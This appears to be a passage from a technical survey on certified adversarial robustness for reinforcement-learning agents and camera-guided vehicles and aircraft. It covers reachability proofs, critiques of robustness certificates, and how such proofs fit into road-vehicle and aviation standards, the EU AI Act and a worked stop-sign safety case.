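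In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Everett, Lütjens and How extended a defence they had introduced in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They assume that the true state lies within a distance ε of the observed one. For each action, their software calculates a lower bound on *Q* over all those possible states, then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

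For example, "straight on" might score 0.8 for the observed position of a pedestrian but between −0.1 and 0.9 for nearby positions. "Turn left" might score between 0.5 and 0.7. An ordinary policy goes straight on, while the robust one turns left because the worst score for that action is higher. The certificate guarantees that turning left earns at most 0.4 less reward than the best action. This limit is the highest upper bound for any action (0.9) minus the lower bound for the chosen one (0.5).

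In one test, a program had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. An attack on its observations cut the average from 200 steps to 105, and the defence restored it to 200. In simulated encounters with another moving agent, the defence reduced collisions, but too large an ε made the robot so cautious that it moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Calculating the bounds took 1.9 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.3 for the ordinary policy.

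The certificate concerns the network's estimate of future reward and assumes the network has learned to estimate it correctly. It does not prove that the robot will avoid a collision. Everett and colleagues also point out that very cautious actions can lead the robot into situations far from its training data, where the estimates are less reliable.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the result of a whole run instead of each action. Their policy adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation. If it succeeds with probability at least *p* when nobody attacks, then under attack it succeeds with probability at least

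Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *B*/σ)

where *B* limits the ℓ2 size of all the attacker's changes taken together over the run. The attacker may watch what happens and save the largest changes for the moments that matter most, such as when the ball nears the paddle in the video game Pong. The proof shows that none of this helps the attacker beyond the stated bound. In the worst case, the attacker might as well make the whole change to a single number in the first observation.

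If "success" means finishing a journey without a crash, this is a proof about behaviour. With *p* = 0.99 and *B* equal to σ, the guaranteed success rate is 91 per cent. Kumar and colleagues estimated *p* from 10,000 runs. Even if none failed, the 95 per cent lower bound on *p* would be about 0.9997, and the guaranteed success rate would be 99.2 per cent. Guaranteeing no more than one crash in a million attacked journeys would take nearly 700 million trial runs without a failure.

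In Pong and the pole-balancing task, the guaranteed score of the smoothed policy was higher than the score an undefended policy achieved under attack. The Pong result was for a single point, which takes about 100 steps, and the certificates did not extend well to a full game.

A sticker would also far exceed the limit. The patch in the earlier comparison of norms changed one 224 by 224 image by about 27 in ℓ2 norm. Repeated over 21 images, the same change has an ℓ2 norm of about 27 × √21, or about 125.

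### Reachability for aircraft and cars with cameras

Reachability analysis works well when a controller receives a few exact numbers. When the controller relies on a camera, engineers need the set of images the machine might receive in each state, and no formula describes every image that looks like a runway.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studied a light aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second in a flight simulator. Software reduces the image from a camera on the aircraft's wing to 8 by 16 pixels. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, *p*, and its heading error, θ, and the controller steers by −0.74*p* − 0.44θ. Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a second network.

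The researchers trained an image generator on 10,000 pictures of the runway. Its inputs are *p*, θ and two more numbers that account for other differences between pictures, such as whether a painted dash is in view. They then joined the generator to the controller to form one network with four inputs instead of 128.

The researchers then divided the possible states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification program calculated the lowest and highest steering angles the controller could output for any image the generator could produce. Using this range and the laws of motion, the researchers worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. They repeated this step until the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

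The analysis proved that an aircraft starting anywhere across the runway's width stays on the runway if its heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, which probably have no room to turn. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

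*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), by Cai, Fan and Bak, made the calculation more precise by treating several steps as one network. This preserves the connections between steps, but each added step makes the network larger and harder to analyse. The paper also introduced an emergency braking problem, in which a car must stop before hitting a stationary obstacle.

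Akinwande and colleagues studied that problem again in September 2026. The car's camera produces 20 images a second, each 32 by 32 pixels. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle, and a learned policy uses this estimate and the car's true speed to set the brakes. The researchers divided the starting states, which cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres a second, into 10,000 cells.

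For each cell, the software first runs many simulations to look for a failure. If it finds none, it calculates the reachable sets forwards from the cell, splitting the problem into smaller parts where the bounds are too loose. It can also work backwards from a collision to find every state that could lead to one. If the forward and backward sets do not overlap, the cell is safe. The team proved 6,536 greyscale cells safe, 3,774 of them by combining the forward and backward calculations.

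| Camera | Verified by | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Cells undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, and the two teams may have used different hardware. Most of the failures are physically unavoidable, because the car can brake at no more than 7.9 metres per second squared and is already too close to stop in about 32 per cent of the starting states.

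The colour result appears to be the most demanding proof so far for a camera-guided machine at this frame rate, although Cai and colleagues had verified most of a simpler version at 10 images a second. The team had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells and estimated that the whole problem would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. They also replaced the original distance estimator, which uses attention, with a simpler network. In 10 GPU-hours, they could verify 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with an attention network of the original size, whose distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

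Neither the taxiing proof nor the braking proof includes an attacker. The braking proof lets the lighting and weather change in the worst possible way from one image to the next, within the range the generator covers. To include a sticker, the generator would need the sticker's pixels as extra inputs. A 5-by-5-pixel color sticker would add 75 inputs to a network that now has only a few.

### Measuring the safety an attack removes

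A yes-or-no proof treats a car that stops a centimetre before an obstacle the same as one that stops 20 metres before it. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024, a different team from PatchCleanser's) defines two measures of the safety margin. Forward safety is the shortest distance between the states the machine can reach and the unsafe states. Backward safety is the shortest distance between the permitted starting states and the starting states that could lead to harm.

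An attack's effect is the ratio of the safety margin under attack to the margin without it. A ratio of 1 means the attack does not reduce the margin. In the researchers' example, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour must start braking at least 40 metres from an obstacle, and normally starts at 60. An attacker who can shift the distance reading by 10 metres makes it start at 50. The margin falls from 20 metres to 10, a ratio of 0.5.

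The same calculation applies to the stop-sign example. Without an attack, the car has 31.25 metres to spare when it first detects the sign. If an attack hides the sign in 20 images, only 1.25 metres remain, so the ratio is 0.04. The car stops in both cases, but in the second case, a wet road could make it overshoot the line.

The researchers use a logic designed for machines that combine software and continuous movement to prove upper limits on the loss of safety. They assume the attacker can shift a reading by a stated amount and do not examine how. A certificate for a perception model could supply that amount if it limited the error in an estimated distance. An attack that hides a sign from the software is harder to describe this way because there is no reading to shift.

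### Why larger proofs are difficult

The main obstacle is the lack of an exact model of how scenes become images, since these proofs cover only images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained their generator on 200 metres of one simulated runway and measured how far each training image was from the closest image it could produce. Akinwande and colleagues built a generator that matches simulated images much better than earlier ones, but no theorem relates its images to those from a real camera. Other researchers have used generators that produce one image per state, as in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025). These are easier to analyse, but Akinwande and colleagues object that they leave out the variation between images that makes the problem hard.

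Katz and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of noise to the generator's images. The proof would then also cover real images close enough to a generated one, but the wider range of inputs would loosen the bounds.

The bounds also become looser over time. If the reachable set overlaps a corner of a cell, the simplest methods continue from the whole cell, so the next step starts from a set that is too large. If each step made the set 1 per cent too wide, it would be almost 11 times its true width after the 238 steps of the braking problem. A controller that steers back towards the centre line counteracts this growth, which helps explain why the taxiing proof could cover an unlimited time.

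Other road users multiply the number of states. The braking problem has two variables, each divided into 100 parts, which gives 10,000 cells. Adding one pedestrian's position and velocity makes six variables and a trillion cells. The greyscale proof took an average of about a tenth of a GPU-hour per cell, so a trillion cells would take 100 billion GPU-hours at that rate. Better methods would not need a uniform grid, but each additional person or vehicle would still make the problem harder.

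The engineers must also choose what to assume about other people's movements. A pedestrian who can run at 3 metres a second could be anywhere within 6 metres after two seconds, and a car that had to allow for every possibility could hardly drive down a busy street. If the engineers instead assume that pedestrians wait at the kerb, the proof does not apply when one steps out. Everett and colleagues tested their defence against an agent that deliberately steered towards the robot. Treating the agent's position as uncertain made the robot keep a greater distance and reduced collisions, but their certificate does not cover the other agent's behaviour.

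## Whether a certificate counts as evidence of safety

The main argument for certification is that a proof about patches covers patterns nobody has designed yet. PatchCleanser's 2021 guarantee applies equally to a sticker designed with a 2026 image generator, provided the sticker fits inside the stated square.

Cullen and colleagues, who criticise how researchers present certificates, accept this part of the case. They describe ordinary defences as responses to particular attacks. Adversarial training stopped attacks that change an image in one step, so attackers took several steps. Researchers answered with defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's probabilities instead of plain labels, and attackers broke that too. A valid certificate ends this cycle for the inputs and changes it covers. The attacker must then find an input without a certificate or go outside the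 threat model, for example by using a larger sticker. Engineers can study how likely that is without guessing how good the next search method will be.

An assessor can also check a certified result by repeating the mask tests on labelled images, which takes no skill in designing attacks. Assessing an empirical defence requires judging whether the testers tried hard enough to break it, which is still unclear for PAD. Because the certified result is a number, such as the 60 per cent certified accuracy of Saxena and colleagues' retrained ResNet-50, a regulator could set a minimum in advance.

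### A classifier that certifies every image

Cullen and colleagues object that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. They state in Theorem 1 that both right and wrong answers can have certificates, so a certificate does not reveal whether someone has attacked the input.

Their example is a classifier that ignores the image and gives the same class an expected 75 per cent of the votes. With σ = 0.5 and all the other votes going to one rival class, the smoothing formula gives a radius of 0.25 × (0.67 + 0.67), or about 0.34. If the constant answer were "Speed Limit 45", a stop sign, a green light and a blank wall would all receive that label with the same certified radius. Each proof would be valid, because no change to the image could alter the output, but the classifier would be useless.

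An image that already contains an attack can also receive a certificate. In the earlier Lipschitz example, an image with a score of 0.8 had a certified radius of 0.8. Suppose a score above zero means "stop sign" and an attacker's change of size 2 lowers the score to −1.2. The classifier now gives the wrong label with a certified radius of 1.2, larger than the 0.8 for the correct label. Cullen and colleagues accept that attacked images may tend to have smaller radii, since attackers usually stop just past the boundary between two labels, but point out that no theorem guarantees this.

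The certificate on the attacked image is more informative if the attacker's limit is known. If no attacker could make a change larger than 1, the unaltered image is within 1 of the image the camera received. A radius of 1.2 around the received image would then prove that both images get the same label. That conclusion is false in this example only because the attacker exceeded the assumed limit. Relying on it therefore requires evidence about what attackers can do, which the certificate cannot provide. MRCert uses similar reasoning for images that may already contain a patch.

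A constant classifier certifies every image but has low certified accuracy. On a test set with equal numbers of 43 kinds of road sign, it would classify one sign in 43 correctly, so its certified accuracy would be 2.3 per cent. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that many academic tests assume knowledge of the true class. Their theorem is therefore a strong objection to trusting a certificate that a car computes on the road, where signs are unlabelled, but a weak objection to certified accuracy measured on labelled images.

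Certified accuracy is measured only on the images in the test set. Cullen and colleagues warn that results on standard datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may not carry over to other data. They recommend Instance Space Analysis, a method of mapping the range of possible inputs to find the kinds that a test set leaves out. For example, a test set of clean signs photographed at noon would leave out dirty signs and signs at dusk.

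### Information for attackers, costs and false assurance

A certificate can help an attacker by showing where not to search. In the Lipschitz example, someone who learns that the radius is 0.8 can skip every smaller change. Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may weaken security, and that only people with trusted access to the model should see them.

Revealing the certified radius to attackers is a modest concern for physical attacks. A car has no reason to display a radius for each camera frame, and an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate it anyway. Knowing the radius only saves time in finding attacks outside the certified region, since there are none inside it. A company can give an assessor the certified accuracy without publishing a radius for every image.

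A more practical problem is that, according to Cullen and colleagues, papers often mention the computers used but rarely compare the computational demands of different methods. Randomised smoothing needs many passes through the network but only enough memory for one copy of it, while interval bounds need few passes and much more memory. The verification competition compares programs under the same conditions, but Cullen and colleagues note that it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. An engineer choosing a method for a car's computer would have to run the comparison themselves.

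A certified radius is also hard to interpret by itself. Cullen and colleagues observe that a radius of 2 around an image might include all the other images in one dataset and none in another. Patch sizes are easier to judge, because an engineer can convert them into centimetres on a sign.

Their most serious warning is that a company that believes its model has a guarantee against attacks may neglect other protections, which would make the certificate what they call "security theater". They compare this to differential privacy, a mathematical method of limiting what published statistics reveal about individuals, where companies can use a guarantee as advertising. They agree that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but think false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. This is a prediction about how people behave, and they do not test it on anyone who relies on certificates.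 Stating the sticker size next to the percentage would remove some of the danger.

The software that computes a certificate can also be wrong. Cullen and colleagues describe most certification code as research code, far from ready for products. They recommend following OpenDP, an open project for differential privacy that checks both its code and its proofs. Researchers in differential privacy found that the way computers round numbers could expose systems to attack even when their mathematics was sound.

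### Two meanings of "certification"

A robustness certificate is a theorem about a network's output near one input. A regulator's certification is an authority's decision that a product meets the rules for its use. That decision rests on evidence about the whole machine, including its brakes, wiring, maintenance and operating limits. A car could therefore fail approval even if its classifier had excellent certified accuracy, and it could gain approval without any robustness certificate.

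A robustness certificate is relevant to regulatory approval because regulators already accept mathematical proof as one kind of evidence. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes traditional certification as a combination of mathematical principles and tests. For ordinary software, engineers can analyse the possible paths through the program and prove that important parts are correct. A neural network has millions of intermediate values with no individual meaning, so there is seldom a written rule to compare them with, and there are too many combinations to check one by one.

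CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that an official of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expected that an AI system for detecting air traffic might gain regulatory certification early in 2026. The system's safety would then be assessed continuously in service. A robustness certificate includes no such later assessment. It remains true of the same network and image whatever else changes.

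### Standards for road vehicles

The closest standard for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Its introduction states that detailed requirements for acceptably safe AI are not possible because the uses vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. The standard instead sets out principles for an assurance argument, much like a safety case, that is specific to each project. A manufacturer could include certified accuracy in that argument, but the standard leaves the choice of evidence to the project.

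ISO is now preparing a fuller series. In March 2026 it abandoned an earlier plan for a second part (ISO, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, 2026). On 7 October 2026 it registered a new project, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), which will set general requirements for any type of AI and leave specific methods to later parts. A separate ISO project, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), began in June. This project would be a natural place to define certified accuracy for cars, but it is still at an early stage.

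ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. A camera system that misreads a dirty sign is a typical case. The same weakness may let a sticker fool the system, but ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards.

Neither ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), the main cybersecurity standard for cars, nor UN Regulation 155 requires certified robustness. The standard describes how to analyse threats and manage risks throughout a vehicle's life, but does not prescribe particular technical solutions. The regulation has legal force in the countries that apply it. To sell new types of vehicle there, a manufacturer needs an approved cybersecurity management system and must show that it has assessed the risks and tested its protections.

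A sticker on a road sign doesn't fit neatly into either safety or security engineering. Safety engineers may treat it as a security matter because someone put it there on purpose, while security engineers may focus on the vehicle's computers and radio links, which the attacker never touches. The manufacturer needs to assign the problem to one of the two teams in its safety case.

NIST AI 100-2, the US standards institute's guide to attacks on machine learning, comes closest to the research literature. Its 2025 edition lists randomised smoothing and formal verification among the defences against altered inputs and discusses their drawbacks, but it imposes no requirements.

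Standards for carrying out such proofs exist. The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 states that formal methods can demonstrate a neural network's robustness to local changes, as an earlier part of the series illustrates. It presents statistical methods as a complement. These documents help engineers who choose to use a proof, but they do not require car makers to use one.

### Aviation guidance

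EASA comes closest to asking for proofs. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, issued in March 2024, covers AI that assists people or acts under their oversight. One objective is for applicants to verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions. The suggested evidence is a set of test cases that includes snow and fog, inputs from outside the intended operating conditions, and "adversarial" cases that may disturb the model's expected behaviour.

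In its guidance, EASA calls formal methods a promising way to meet this objective but adds that they appear "limited to local evaluations". A robustness certificate has that limitation because it covers only inputs close to one image, not the whole range of conditions in which an aircraft may fly. EASA suggests using formal methods to search for adversarial inputs that engineers could add to the training data, which is a way to find failures and not a proof that there are none.

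Formal methods have a stronger role later in the process, when engineers prepare a network for installation in an aircraft. They often compress or convert it first, and EASA expects that they will need specific methods, such as formal ones, to show that the network has kept its properties. A robustness certificate for the original network does not automatically apply to a compressed version, because the parameters have changed.

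EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concluded that formal methods can help assess stability and robustness for several of these objectives, but did not recommend a particular method. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that regulators have not yet issued guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use for EASA's concepts.

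EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. It published a first proposal for detailed specifications in November 2025, according to its paper for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026). The paper lists robustness testing among the expected evidence but doesn't mention proofs. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to each area of aviation. A new edition of the guidance, open for comment until 12 August 2026, adds operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). That part would probably cover an autonomous drone.

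### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. It does not specify a certified radius or any other form of proof. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes robustness to adversarial examples from natural robustness, which concerns unplanned changes in the data, such as those caused by a hospital's switch to a new X-ray machine.

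Article 15 also does not apply directly to cars or aircraft. Section B of the Act's first annex lists product laws that keep their own approval systems, including those for motor vehicles and aviation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, provides that only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in those products, and Article 15 is not one of them.

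The requirements can affect vehicles indirectly. Under Article 109, the European Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, when it adopts certain detailed rules about AI safety components in vehicles. Article 108 amends the aviation law similarly. These duties took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

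Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the postponed date for high-risk AI in the products listed in Section A. Cars are not among those products, so the date is not a deadline for car makers to comply with Article 15. Their obligations depend on what the Commission writes into vehicle law, and the phrase "taking into account" leaves the Commission considerable freedom.

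A draft European standard shows how Article 15 may work for the systems the article covers. The table of contents of DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition of draft standard prEN 18282, lists measures against adversarial attacks, adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. The headings on verification all refer to testing. A proof could support some of the acceptance criteria, and the clause on the attacker's knowledge would be easy to satisfy, since a patch proof holds even if the attacker knows everything.

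### A certificate inside a safety case

A certificate can support only one step in a safety case. The example below uses the small traffic-sign classifier described earlier, whose proof covers a single sticker about 12 centimetres wide on a real stop sign.

| Part of the argument | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sticker up to 12 cm wide will not make the car pass a stop line | All the rows below |
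| Threat model | One square sticker, any pattern, anywhere on the sign | Records of vandalism and trials of what people can attach unnoticed |
| Fit to the real camera | The sticker changes only pixels inside the assumed square | Photographs of signs with and without stickers, at several distances and in different light |
| Proof | No permitted pattern changes the right label | Certified accuracy on signs from the roads the car will use |
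| Vehicle behaviour | A correct label makes the car stop in time | Closed-loop simulation and track tests |
| Remaining risk | Larger or multiple stickers, signs without a certificate, other kinds of attack | Maps, other sensors and monitoring in service |

In this example, if a sticker hides the sign from the detector, the classifier never receives a picture of the sign and the proof is irrelevant. To close this gap, the safety case would need a separate guarantee for the detector, or a map that lists the sign.

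Simple arithmetic shows how much the proof can contribute. Let *c* be the share of attacks that fall inside the threat model and *a* the share of signs with a valid certificate for the right label. If the two are independent, the proof defeats a share *ca* of attacks. In the worst case all the others succeed, so the guaranteed upper limit on the attacker's success rate is

1 − *ca*

If half of all attacks fall inside the threat model, the retrained ResNet-50's certified accuracy of 60 per cent gives a limit of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70 per cent. Raising certified accuracy to 95 per cent would lower the limit only to about 53 per cent. Even 100 per cent would leave it at 50 per cent, because the proof would still not cover half the attacks. Beyond a certain point, better evidence about attackers is therefore more useful than a stronger proof.

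The safety case needs a risk figure, which is this limit multiplied by the number of attacks per journey and the chance that a successful attack causes harm. Nobody can yet calculate it, because incident records give no reliable figure for the number of attacks. The certificate in this example still guarantees a worst case 30 per cent lower than without any proof, whatever the number of attacks.

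Even that figure assumes that attackers don't adapt to the defence. The share *c* might describe vandals who know nothing about it, but an attacker who learns that it covers a single 12-centimetre sticker can use two stickers or a poster, and *c* falls to zero. The certificate may still help by forcing that attacker to use something more conspicuous. Evidence for this benefit would come from studies of how soon people notice and remove large stickers.

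The safety case must also count the errors that the defence introduces. On unaltered signs, the retrained and defended ResNet-50 had an error rate 5.5 percentage points higher than the undefended one. Suppose, in the defence's favour, that attacks always fool the undefended network and that the defended one reads attacked signs as well as clean ones, at 93.7 per cent. If a share *q* of signs carries an attack, the defence prevents more misreadings than it causes only when

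0.937*q* > 0.055(1 − *q*)

This holds when *q* is above about 5.5 per cent, or one sign in 18. No public record suggests that attacks are anywhere near that common.

The comparison counts all misreadings equally, which may understate the defence's value. An isolated error rarely matters, but an attacker can choose a busy junction and a pattern that causes misreadings in frame after frame. A manufacturer could also use the defended network only as a second opinion, so its mistakes would not replace correct readings. A designer who relies on either argument must support it with tests of the whole car.

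The assurance argument also needs regular revision, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes a section on re-evaluating it periodically while vehicles are in use. If the manufacturer retrains the network, engineers must compute the certificates again, because each proof applies to one exact set of parameters. If the police start finding signs with two stickers, a proof that covers only one sticker remains valid, but it supports the claim that the car is safe less strongly than before.
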